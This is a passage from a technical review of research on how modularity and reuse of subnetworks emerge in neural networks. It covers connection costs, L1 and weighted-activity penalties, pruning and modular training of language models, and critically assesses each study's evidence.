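Suppose $M$ is 10. A dedicated pathway serves one route, so both fractions are 1/100. A fully shared pathway serves all 100 routes, so the fractions are 1/10 and 1. Every route that uses a weight contributes to its gradient, so at the same weight strengths, the shared pathway's input and output weights learn 10 times as fast as those of a dedicated pathway, and its hidden weights learn 100 times as fast. Once the shared pathway has removed the error, almost no gradient remains to train the slower pathways.

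Reuse also helped the networks generalise. In a simulation with seven input sets and seven output sets, Saxe and colleagues trained each input set with only four of the output sets. The network represented the same item in the same way whichever input set it came from, and it performed perfectly on the untrained routes from input to output. On versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with transformed images and labels, performance on untrained routes became nearly perfect once training covered about 40% of all routes.

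Training favours sharing only if the initial weights are small and the training covers enough routes. Large random weights already provide enough features to fit the training routes, so the network barely changes its internal representations. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes but failed on the others. If each input set goes to only a few outputs during training, sharing has only a weak advantage.

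Most importantly, Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. The gates determine where data go, and the weights determine what happens to them. Csordás and colleagues think ordinary networks fail to learn this separation. The theory therefore predicts reuse once the routing problem is solved, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will solve it.

Double addition also gives sharing little advantage. It uses only two of the four possible routes, from a and b to the first set of outputs and from c and d to the second. A shared hidden part would be trained on both sums, but each set of input and output weights would still be trained on only one. Adding the other two routes, so that either pair could go to either set of outputs, would test whether the network learns a single adder when sharing has a larger advantage.

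### Networks that learn their own gates

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ReLU networks, which have to learn their own gating. A ReLU neuron's weights determine both when it is active and what it computes, much as in the routing explanation.

They first showed that learning speed can predict which solution a ReLU network finds. They used four examples that a network could classify with a linear boundary or with a separate pathway for each example. The linear boundary was faster to learn when the gap between the classes was wide, and the separate pathways were faster when it was narrow. The ReLU network's loss closely followed that of the faster solution, even when the separate pathways were faster and a linear boundary would still have worked.

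In the main task, a network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must list the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context, and others in only one. A strictly modular network might have a shared part for the common properties and a separate part for each context.

The ReLU network instead had one group of neurons that was active in all three contexts and three other groups that were each active in two. No neurons were specific to a single context. Each of these three groups also produced incorrect outputs, which the other groups had to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues prove that, on this task, a network with one hidden layer learns faster with this arrangement than with any other it could use.

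With more contexts, the neurons became less specialised, with each context-dependent group active in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer made the first layer fully shared, while the second kept a similar arrangement. The fastest solution can therefore involve a lot of reuse without strict modules, because parts that must cancel each other's errors are not independent. These results come from small, highly structured tasks, and the method is informative only when a network has few distinct pathways.

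### When reuse should appear, and what large models imply

The explanations and the neural race theory make different predictions about when ordinary networks should reuse their parts.

| Account | Conditions that should favour reuse |
|---|---|
| Routing | Data reach the shared part in the same form, for example through the same input weights |
| Indifference | Some cost or bias in training makes a shared solution better than a mixed one |
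| Spare capacity | Free weights run out, or weight decay makes copies costly |
| Data | Varied examples show that the same operation applies to different inputs |
| Neural race | Routing is already solved, training covers many overlapping routes, and the initial weights are small |

Han and colleagues found that different kinds of tasks depend on largely different neurons in large language models. This specialisation is weak evidence against most of these explanations, because routing and spare capacity mainly explain why networks do not reuse subnetworks, and the finding does not show whether they do.

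Han and colleagues' finding that different domains depend on very different neurons counts against a strong form of the indifference explanation. If training favoured separate neurons and rotated mixtures equally, the domains should not be separated in this way. But this equality is exact only in linear networks, and the neurons they studied are non-linear. Their results suggest that something in the training of large models favours separate neurons for broad domains, but do not show what it is or whether it also separates the individual steps of a task.

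The data explanation fits the large models fairly well. Broad subjects such as grammar and physics can vary separately in text, and a large training set contains many combinations of them. Finer factors may occur together more often, so the neurons that represent them should be more mixed. Han and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they grouped their results by broad domain.

More specifically, routing implies that a Transformer that computes a×b×c one multiplication at a time should have a separate multiplier in each of two layers. A researcher could test this by finding the neurons for the second multiplication and checking whether removing them leaves the first intact.

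## Changing tasks and costly connections as causes of modules

An ordinary loss does little to favour modules, so researchers have tried changing the tasks or penalising connections. Both changes produced modular networks in simulated evolution. In networks trained by gradient descent, similar changes produce specialised subnetworks more reliably than reused ones.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

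In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published simulations in which small networks evolved to perform a task. In such simulations, the networks that perform best leave the most copies, random mutations alter the copies, and the cycle repeats for thousands of generations.

One task uses an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. In one version, the network must answer yes if there is an object on both sides, and in the other, if there is one on either side. Networks that evolved with a fixed goal did not become modular. When the goal kept changing but the subgoals stayed the same, networks became modular and adapted quickly to each change.

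To see why modules help here, suppose a network has one neuron for each side, which outputs 1 if that side contains an object and −1 if not. An output neuron adds these two values and a bias, and a positive total means yes. With a bias of −1, the total is positive only if both sides contain an object. With a bias of 1, one object is enough. Changing a single bias therefore switches the network between the tasks, while a network without separate detectors would probably need many changes.

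*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied this process in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An example with two weights shows the basic idea. Suppose a network's output is $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$. In one environment, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 work, such as ½ and ½. In another, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the right answer is still 1, so $a_1-a_2$ must be 1. Only $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$ work in both environments, and these weights make the output depend on the first input alone.

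In that example, training on both environments at once would have the same effect as alternating between them. The retina goals, however, require different answers to the same image, so a network can learn both at once only if an extra input indicates which goal applies.

It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough to matter. An engineer using the method would also need to know which subgoals the tasks share, and finding them is much of what self-modularisation is supposed to do.

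### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations to detect objects on both sides of the retina. In half of the experiments, they selected networks only for accuracy. In the other half, they also selected for low connection cost a quarter of the time. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, with its neurons placed to minimise the sum.

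The table compares the best networks from 50 runs of each kind. The last two rows come from a further experiment, in which networks that had mastered one goal had to adapt to the other.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
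| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to go from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to go from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for accurate networks with every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at all levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone does not produce modules. However, the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular.

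A higher Q does not by itself show that a network has found the parts of its task. The connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task with no natural parts, detecting whether any four pixels were on. Even among random networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. The best evidence is therefore that a network separates the left and right inputs and has neurons that solve one side, but both features were missing from many runs.

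The layout of the retina doesn't explain the result. Penalising the number of connections, whatever their length, also raised modularity. Penalising length still raised it when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs. Making mutations that remove connections ten times as common as mutations that add them reduced neither the number of connections nor the entanglement.

A connection cost in a fixed environment gave about the same Q as changing goals did at their most effective, and the two together gave a higher Q than either alone. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that the cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without it, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical. In simulations of gene networks, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that having few connections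 amplifies other causes of modularity, such as selection for a second pattern of gene activity.

### From evolution to gradient descent

These results might not hold for gradient descent, for two reasons. First, a random mutation to an entangled network is likely to damage something, so networks whose parts can change separately have an advantage. Gradient descent calculates a coordinated change to all the weights, which makes entanglement less of a handicap. Second, evolution can add and remove connections, while gradient descent on its own almost never makes a weight exactly zero.

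Whether a network becomes modular also depends on how its connection strengths change. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.01. Adding a random number of around 0.1 makes it about ten times as strong, but multiplying it by a number between 0.9 and 1.1 leaves it close to zero. Friedlander and colleagues found that when the task had separate parts, multiplication led to modular networks and addition did not.

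Gradient descent adds a step to each weight, so it seems closer to the additive changes that did not produce modules. The resemblance is imperfect because gradient steps are not random. In a deep network, the gradient for a weight also shrinks when the other weights on its path are small, so weak pathways tend to grow slowly, as they do when weights change by multiplication.

Clune and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which a preference for short connections made networks more modular as they learned, without evolution. Later researchers could not reproduce this result with other learning algorithms.

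### Giving neurons a position

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the connection cost to gradient descent with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space and minimise

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}|w_{ij}|,\qquad d_{ij}=A|x_i-x_j|+y$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the horizontal positions of two neurons in adjacent layers, and $y$ is the distance between the layers. The biases have a similar penalty. If $A$ is 0, every connection has the same length and the method reduces to L1 regularisation.

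In one set of experiments, $A$ is 2 and $y$ is 0.1. A connection to a neuron directly above has a length of 0.1, while a connection halfway across the layer has a length of 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. The penalty for the same weight is therefore 11 times as large on the longer connection.

Gradient descent can't move a neuron, so a useful neuron in a bad position could keep its long connections. Every 200 steps, the algorithm picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and, for each one, makes the swap within the layer that most reduces the connection penalty. Neurons keep their connections when they move, so the network's output does not change.

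In one test, a network received four numbers and had to compute

$$y_1=x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4),\qquad y_2=(x_1+x_3)^3$$

The network split into two parallel modules, one connected only to $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only to $x_1$ and $x_3$. The error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a regression problem, L1 alone gave a sparse network with no clear modules and a higher error.

Another network had to output $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$. One of its layers ended up with only three active neurons, one for each square, so the three outputs share the result $x_1^2$. But the network still has to learn squaring separately for each input. It reuses a result, whereas a network with a shared adder would reuse an operation on new inputs.

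Modules that are clearly separate in a network's wiring can also do the same job in different ways. A network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network combines the modules' answers, as in a vote.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons on a grid, trained on the 20 neuroscience tasks that Yang's group had used. With the penalty, neurons with similar functions were much closer together than when the researchers shuffled their positions. The results were similar on 84 harder tasks.

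Networks trained with L1 or no penalty did no better than their shuffled versions, but this is weak evidence that they lack modules. Without a penalty on distance, a neuron's position has no effect on training, so neighbours can have similar functions only by chance. A fairer comparison would use a measure such as Q, which is calculated from the connections alone.

### Five rules in one sparse network

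Functional modules may not require a penalty based on distance. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, used an ordinary L1 penalty, which favours separate neurons over rotated mixtures. Filan and colleagues had found that networks trained with L1 divide into groups less well than their shuffled versions, but they measured wiring, whereas Shi and colleagues measured which outputs depend on each weight.

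The network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It receives two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits (bits), and computes five rules at once: a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b). Each rule has its own seven output neurons, which give the last seven bits of the answer.

For each weight, Shi and colleagues estimate how much each rule's outputs would change if they set the weight to zero. They keep the quarter of weights in each layer that matter most to each rule. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's specialisation is

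$$z=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, a weight that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and a weight that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median specialisation scores for the weights leading into the three hidden layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, the score for the deepest layer rose to 0.883, while the first layer stayed weakly specialised. Doubling the penalty gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. An L2 penalty produced less specialisation in the deeper layers.

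The researchers then kept only the weights selected for one rule, together with all the biases. These subnetworks preserved much of the accuracy on their own rule but did worse on the others. The same happened with logical rules, images of digits and a small Transformer. These tests show that the selected weights are enough for the rule, but not that the full network depends on them.

The accuracies also need careful interpretation because they count individual bits rather than whole answers. A network that always output zeros would get about 57% of the bits right on a(a+b), since products are more often even than odd. The least accurate full network got 78% of the bits right. If its errors in the seven bits were independent, it would get the whole answer right only about 18% of the time.

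### How much the separate outputs explain

The specialisation in the last hidden layer may come largely from giving each rule its own output neurons. L1 removes connections that a network doesn't need, including those from the last hidden layer to the outputs. If a neuron in that layer stays connected to only one rule's output neurons, the weights into it can affect only that rule. Earlier weights reach the outputs through many neurons, so they are more likely to affect several rules.

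Separate outputs alone are not enough to separate the rules, because the network without a penalty also had them and scored only 0.277. But the L1 penalty may work only with them. In the experiment by Csordás and colleagues, addition and multiplication shared their output neurons. Training Shi's network with shared outputs would show whether L1 still separates the rules.

A test that requires no retraining would be to divide the trained network's 35 output neurons into five arbitrary groups, each with bits from several rules. If each neuron in the last hidden layer serves just one output bit, the weights leading into that layer would score 1 for the arbitrary groups as well as for the real rules. A high score for the arbitrary groups would therefore mean that the network specialises by output bit, regardless of which rule the bit belongs to.

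Shi and colleagues also recombined their subnetworks without further training. They ran the addition subnetwork on a and b, rounded its outputs to bits, and fed the result into the multiplication subnetwork along with a, which gives a(a+b). They also computed a² and ab separately and added them. With the two strongest penalties they report, both methods computed a(a+b) at least as well as the full network did.

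This shows that the extracted parts work on numbers from other parts. But the researchers chose the order of the operations and carried the data between separate copies of the network, so they solved the routing problem by hand. Recombination also worked without the penalty, though with much larger subnetworks. It may not require modules at all, since an experimenter could feed the full network's answer for a+b back into its inputs and read off the product, even if addition and multiplication were completely entangled. Comparing recombination in the full network with recombination of the extracted subnetworks would show what the subnetworks add.

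### Pruning finds what many outputs share

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, looked for both separation and sharing in tasks built from simple logical operations. They first trained ordinary networks with a mild L2 penalty. In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the remaining inputs. They measured the strength of the link between an input and an output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path between them and summing the products. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the unnecessary links were not significantly weaker than the necessary ones.

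In another task, 16 outputs all depended on the same few intermediate results. Two hidden layers of three and two neurons are enough to compute these results, but wider networks use nearly all their neurons to do it. L2 does not discourage this. If a neuron has one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, their squares add up to 2. Two copies of the neuron with weights of 0.707 together produce the same output, and their four squared weights also add up to 2.

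The researchers therefore pruned the networks in two stages:

1. Train the network, remove the neurons whose removal should affect the loss least, and retrain it. Repeat until accuracy falls, then go back a step and remove fewer neurons at a time.
2. Do the same with individual connections, removing the smallest weights first.

Pruning connections alone separated unrelated inputs and outputs, but often did not reveal shared parts with many internal connections. Removing neurons before pruning connections forced the network to concentrate shared work in a few neurons. An algorithm then grouped neurons that lead to the same later neurons, without using information about the task's structure. When a network had to recognise two handwritten digits, the algorithm found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. On a harder task that combined the digits, the algorithm usually failed to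 separate the middle layers.

Patil and colleagues recovered a shared part more often when more outputs used it, possibly because sharing then saves more connections. If a neuron combines three inputs and $n$ outputs need the result, sharing it takes $3+n$ connections, compared with $3n$ if each output could combine the inputs itself. With one output, sharing takes four connections instead of three, but with 16 outputs it takes 19 instead of 48. Pressure to use few connections should therefore favour sharing only when several outputs need the same result.

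This is again reuse of a result, which Patil and colleagues distinguish from reuse of an operation. They say that a network with a fixed flow of data has to relearn an operation for each new set of inputs. Their method would help a network compute a+b once and send the result to many places, but it would not help the network use the same adder for c+d.

### More tasks than a network has room for

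A shortage of neurons may have a similar effect without any penalty. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained recurrent networks of different sizes on up to 20 neuroscience tasks. With 64 neurons, the number of tasks had no clear effect on Q. With 25 or 16 neurons, too few to learn the tasks well, networks trained on more tasks were more modular.

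They also compared networks that had 800 connections from the start with networks that began with none and gained ten after every 500 batches of training. The growing networks became more modular, whether new connections were random or tended to link nearby neurons. This may be because early connections had more time to strengthen. Q depends on connection strength, so a few strong early connections could raise it even if the parts do not have distinct functions.

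*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), a larger study from the same group, found that networks became most modular when they learned tasks one after another, and that these networks kept performing well after selective pruning. According to Shi and colleagues, the study also found that keeping a modular pattern of connections while resetting the weights can help a network learn, especially when it is small. This result suggests that the wiring itself is useful, but it doesn't show that two tasks use the same part for a common step. Wu and Gu do suggest that small networks may become modular because this lets them reuse circuits.

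### Which pressures produce reuse

These experiments measure different things, and only some test reuse. The table gives the size of one of the larger networks in each group.

| Pressure | Specialisation | Reuse | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goals or connection cost, in evolution | Often separate detectors for left and right | The same detectors can serve a new goal | At most 106 connections |
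| Penalty on distance | Separate modules for unrelated formulas | Several outputs share a result | 400 recurrent neurons |
| L1 penalty | Strong in late layers, perhaps because of separate outputs | Only when researchers route the data | 194,700 weights |
| Pruning neurons, then connections | Separate modules for unrelated inputs | Several outputs share a result, more reliably with more outputs | Nearly 10 million weights before pruning |
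| Many tasks in a small network | Not tested directly, but wiring becomes more modular | Not tested | 16 to 84 neurons |

Penalties on connections are the best-supported cause of specialisation, particularly when a task has separate inputs or outputs. They can also encourage a network to reuse a result, because sending one result to several places takes fewer connections than computing it several times. None of these experiments shows that a network will learn to send different inputs through the same operation.

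Double addition would be a good test of whether costly connections lead a network to reuse an operation. A researcher could train the network of Csordás and colleagues with an L1 penalty or with pruning, presenting one pair of numbers at a time so that a single adder could serve both. If the weight masks for a+b and c+d then selected the same hidden weights, the network would have learned to reuse one adder for both sums. Even a clear success would be at a much smaller scale than the language models in which Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, which have at least 24 billion parameters.

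## Penalties on activity and on links between groups

L1 and L2 penalise a large weight equally whether the neuron feeding into it is usually active or usually silent. A penalty that combines weights with activity has separated unrelated functions in small networks. Researchers have also trained networks directly to divide into groups. The resulting groups are well separated but don't necessarily perform different functions.

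### Noise that grows with activity

Biological neurons are noisy, and their noise tends to grow with their activity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete tested whether such noise makes artificial networks modular. They built on the simulations by McCourt and colleagues, in which random errors made evolving networks of switches modular.

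The network has four inputs, three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Each output is a different random non-linear function of one input, so a modular network would have four separate channels. During training, the researchers add random noise $\eta$ to each hidden neuron's activation $h$. The noise averages zero, and its variance is

$$\langle\eta^2\rangle=\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha}$$

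where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how it grows with activity. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and a neuron's activation is 4, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0, 0.2 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 2. The middle case resembles Poisson noise, whose variance is proportional to the average activity.

The researchers counted modules by grouping neurons that have strong incoming weights from the same neurons in the previous layer. Four groups formed when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0. They also did not form in a linear network with $\alpha$ at 2. However, the linear network had no biases and an easier task, returning its inputs unchanged, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of non-linearity.

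Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate. The researchers chose a $\sigma$ of 0.1 as a reasonable compromise.

### Turning the noise into a penalty

Noise also slows training, so Qian and colleagues looked for a penalty with the same effect. In a network with one hidden layer, noise changes output $i$ by $\sum_j W_{ij}\eta_j$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$. To find the expected extra loss, they square this change and average over the noise. The noise in different neurons is independent, so the products of different neurons' noise average zero. Only the squared terms remain:

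$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

A neuron therefore adds a lot to the sum if it is both active and strongly connected to the next layer. For example, if $\alpha$ is 2, a neuron with an activation of 3 and outgoing weights of 1 and 0.5 adds 9 × (1 + 0.25) = 11.25.

When $\alpha$ is 0, activity drops out and the formula becomes an L2 penalty, which doesn't distinguish separate neurons from rotated mixtures. When $\alpha$ is 2, the earlier example of a network that returns two inputs shows how non-linearity can make the penalty differ between them. Suppose the inputs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 4. With one input per neuron, the squared activations sum to 10.7 on average. The 45-degree mixture needs a bias of 2.83 to keep ReLU from cutting off negative values, which raises the average to 18.7. The outgoing weights have the same total effect in both networks,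 so the penalty is lower for separate neurons.

A linear network needs no such bias. If its inputs average zero and vary independently by the same amount, both arrangements have the same penalty, which agrees with the linear experiment.

In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, mixed neurons also incur a larger penalty because of the extra bias. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) had already found that limiting activity and forbidding negative values can make single neurons respond to single factors. The theory fits Qian's networks only approximately, because they use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

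For deep networks, Qian and colleagues add up the same expression over all layers:

$$L_{\text{WA}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big(W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big)^2\,\big|h^{(\ell)}_j\big|^{\alpha}$$

This penalty, called the weighted-activity penalty, measures the noise passed from each layer to the next but not what happens to that noise later. Networks trained with the penalty and without noise still formed four modules, whether $\alpha$ was 1 or 2.

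Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted penalty avoids this because a neuron with weak outgoing connections receives almost no penalty, so it can become active again if it is useful. An L2 penalty produced no modules. Networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons were less modular than those with ReLU, even with the weighted penalty. Tanh and sigmoid level off for large inputs, which weakens the penalty's effect. But the measure only detects groups of neurons, so it could miss modules that lie in directions of activity, as in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

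### Dropout, spare copies and mixed inputs

The same theory could also explain the effects of dropout. If dropout sets an activation $h$ to zero with probability $p$, it adds noise of $-h$ with that probability and no noise otherwise. The average squared noise is $ph^2$, which grows with activity as it does when $\alpha$ is 2. In Qian's experiment, a dropout rate of 5% produced modules.

This may help explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made networks more clusterable. Lange and colleagues had instead linked dropout to neurons that are near-copies of each other. The two explanations are compatible, because noise also favours copies. Suppose $n$ identical neurons replace one neuron, each with $1/n$ of its outgoing weight. Their contribution to the outgoing penalty is

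$$n\left(\frac{W}{n}\right)^2h^2=\frac{W^2h^2}{n}$$

Ten copies therefore reduce this part of the penalty to a tenth, because their independent errors partly cancel out. The penalty can separate unrelated functions while encouraging duplication within each module. It also does not directly reward using one module for two inputs. Qian's main task could not test this kind of reuse, because its four functions were all different. Applying the same function to two inputs would be a useful test, if the network could process them one at a time.

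The penalty can also produce a modular solution when the network has to mix some of its inputs or outputs. In one task, the network had to mix two of the four inputs by a 45-degree rotation before applying the functions. In another, it had to apply the functions first and then mix two of the results. The network mixed signals only in the layer where it had to, which was the first layer in the first task and the last layer in the second, and kept four separate channels elsewhere.

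Even with the penalty, the number of examples needed for modules to form still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What modules improved, and how they got there

Qian and colleagues added noise to networks after training. With enough training examples, networks trained with the weighted penalty had a lower error than those trained with L2, and this advantage appeared as the weighted-penalty networks became modular. One possible reason is that a mixed network relies on unwanted signals cancelling each other, and noise disrupts the cancellation. But the penalty was designed to reduce the damage from noise, so it might have helped even without modules.

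The tests of generalisation used a different kind of network. The researchers built the modules in from the start and trained with only weight decay. Each task combined two inputs as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\chi\big[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)\big]$$

where $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and $\chi$ are functions of one variable. The modular network processed each input separately before combining the results. The researchers compared it with a fully connected network and with one that had the same narrow middle as the modular network but a fully connected first layer.

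In one task, networks had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs. They were trained only on regions where both inputs had the same sign, then tested on regions where the signs differed. The modular network usually did about as well on the new regions as on the old ones, while the other two did much worse. Its modules had learned to square their inputs, as the formula requires. Results were similar for functions built from random sine waves.

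In a separate experiment with four inputs, when each module had one layer, the shared layers after it sometimes did part of its computation. With two or more layers, the modules learned the non-linear functions themselves.

Even with the right wiring, two or three of 20 modular networks learned the wrong bell-shaped function. The correct answer depends on $x_1^2+x_2^2$, but a module can instead give the square the same sign as its input, and the next part can ignore the sign of the total. This solution also fits the training examples, and it works whenever the inputs have the same sign. But if they are 0.5 and −0.5, the signed squares cancel and the network returns 1 instead of the correct 0.37.

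These tests support the idea that suitable modules help a network generalise, but they don't show that modules created by the weighted penalty do. A direct test would train one group of networks with the penalty and another with L2, then compare them on new regions of input.

### Rewarding separation directly

Filan and colleagues tried to make networks easier to divide by penalising the eigenvalues they had used for clustering. If the first $k$ eigenvalues of a network's Laplacian are close to zero, its neurons divide into $k$ groups with few strong links between them. Gradient descent can lower an eigenvalue because its derivative has a simple form. For a symmetric version of the Laplacian with the same eigenvalues,

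$$\frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial L_{ij}}=u_iu_j$$

where $u$ is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1. The researchers use this to calculate how each weight affects the eigenvalue. They also rescale the weights into and out of each neuron in a way that preserves the network's output, so that the penalty can't fall just because some neurons use larger weights than others.

They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small networks trained on shrunken MNIST images. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind. A lower n-cut means less link strength between groups.

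| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut both with and without pruning. But without pruning, the penalised networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled versions, so their lower n-cut isn't evidence that their weights were arranged in an unusually modular way. With pruning, the arrangement did become more modular, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, which Filan and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy.

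A simpler method worked better in their larger fully connected networks. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and between neurons with different tags by 0.6, which kept the average weight size the same. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy.

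The method had little effect in convolutional networks, though the researchers used a weaker version there. Because the tags were random, the method's success in the fully connected networks shows that a network can keep strong structure unrelated to its task.

### Training for preset groups

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) added a training reward for keeping a network's weights inside groups. They first trained a network for one pass through the data, divided a layer into four groups by spectral clustering, and then trained for ten more passes with the reward. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks reached a clusterability of 0.99 and performed about as well as ordinary ones.

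Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, simplified the method by choosing equal groups of neighbouring neurons in advance. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_u C_u$$

where $C_u$ is the share of squared weight that lies inside the groups in weight matrix $u$. The earlier version did not square the weights, so positive and negative weights could cancel in the score.

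Starting with groups found by clustering gave no lasting advantage. This is unsurprising in a new network, because its neurons are interchangeable before training, but more surprising in a language model that has already learned to use its neurons. In Pythia-70m, two passes of further training raised $C$ from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

How much clusterability a network can gain without losing performance depends on the network. A one-layer Transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with almost no weight between groups in any of its components. In GPT-2 small, the researchers increased the clusterability of each feed-forward matrix until performance began to suffer. The matrices leading into the hidden neurons could generally become more clustered than those leading out. The paper's latest revision, *Studying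 Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that Google's language model Gemma performed worse after modular training.

Links between groups can still make up a substantial share of the total link strength when $C$ is high. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, where all links inside groups share one strength and all links between groups share another. If $C$ is 0.97, a link between groups is about a tenth as strong as a link inside one. But there are three times as many links between groups, so together they account for nearly a quarter of the total link strength.

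$C$ can also rise even if the links between groups don't weaken. If the squared weights inside groups add up to 6 and those between groups to 4, $C$ is 0.6. Making every weight inside the groups five times as large raises $C$ to 150/154, or 0.97.

### Separate groups that do the same job

The 2024 paper and the first 2025 version both report that the groups specialise. In the 2025 example, one group was enough to recognise deer in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network could no longer recognise deer without it. But an ordinary network, trained without separating its neurons into groups, can also depend on particular neurons to recognise deer. To show that modular training causes specialisation, the researchers needed to run the same test on groups of neurons in those networks.

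The latest revision finds no more task specialisation in modular models than in ordinary ones. This reverses the most important claim of the earlier versions.

The published GPT-2 results were already ambiguous. Golechha and colleagues left only one of the four modules on at a time and checked whether the model still answered correctly. In the main text, they describe the results as the number of modules each example needs, and conclude that most examples need only one or two after modular training. But in the appendix, they say they counted how many modules failed when used alone. By that definition, a count of one means each of the other three modules was enough by itself, which suggests redundancy rather than specialisation.

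In the ordinary model, no single module was enough in about 30% of examples, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The modular model therefore needs fewer modules at once, but this doesn't show that its modules do different things. The test also leaves the attention layers on, so some answers may not depend on any of the four modules.

The loss allows this kind of duplication. In the CIFAR-10 network, every group can receive information from the whole image, and every group connects to all ten outputs. Training could therefore produce four small classifiers that each recognise every class, and the network would combine their answers. There would be no weight between the groups, so $C$ would be 1, even though all four did the same job.

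Weighted activity worked differently in Qian's task, where each output depended on one input. Separate wiring does restrict what a group of neurons can compute there, because a group that receives information from only one input can't compute a function of the others. Béna and Goodman likewise found that specialisation requires meaningfully separable features in the environment and is more likely when resources are limited, but a reward for preset groups provides neither condition.

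The remaining benefit is that modular networks have smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that a network didn't need for recognising a given CIFAR-10 class. The circuits left in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in modular networks. On MNIST, the average difference was about 38%, ranging from 8% to 68% depending on the digit.

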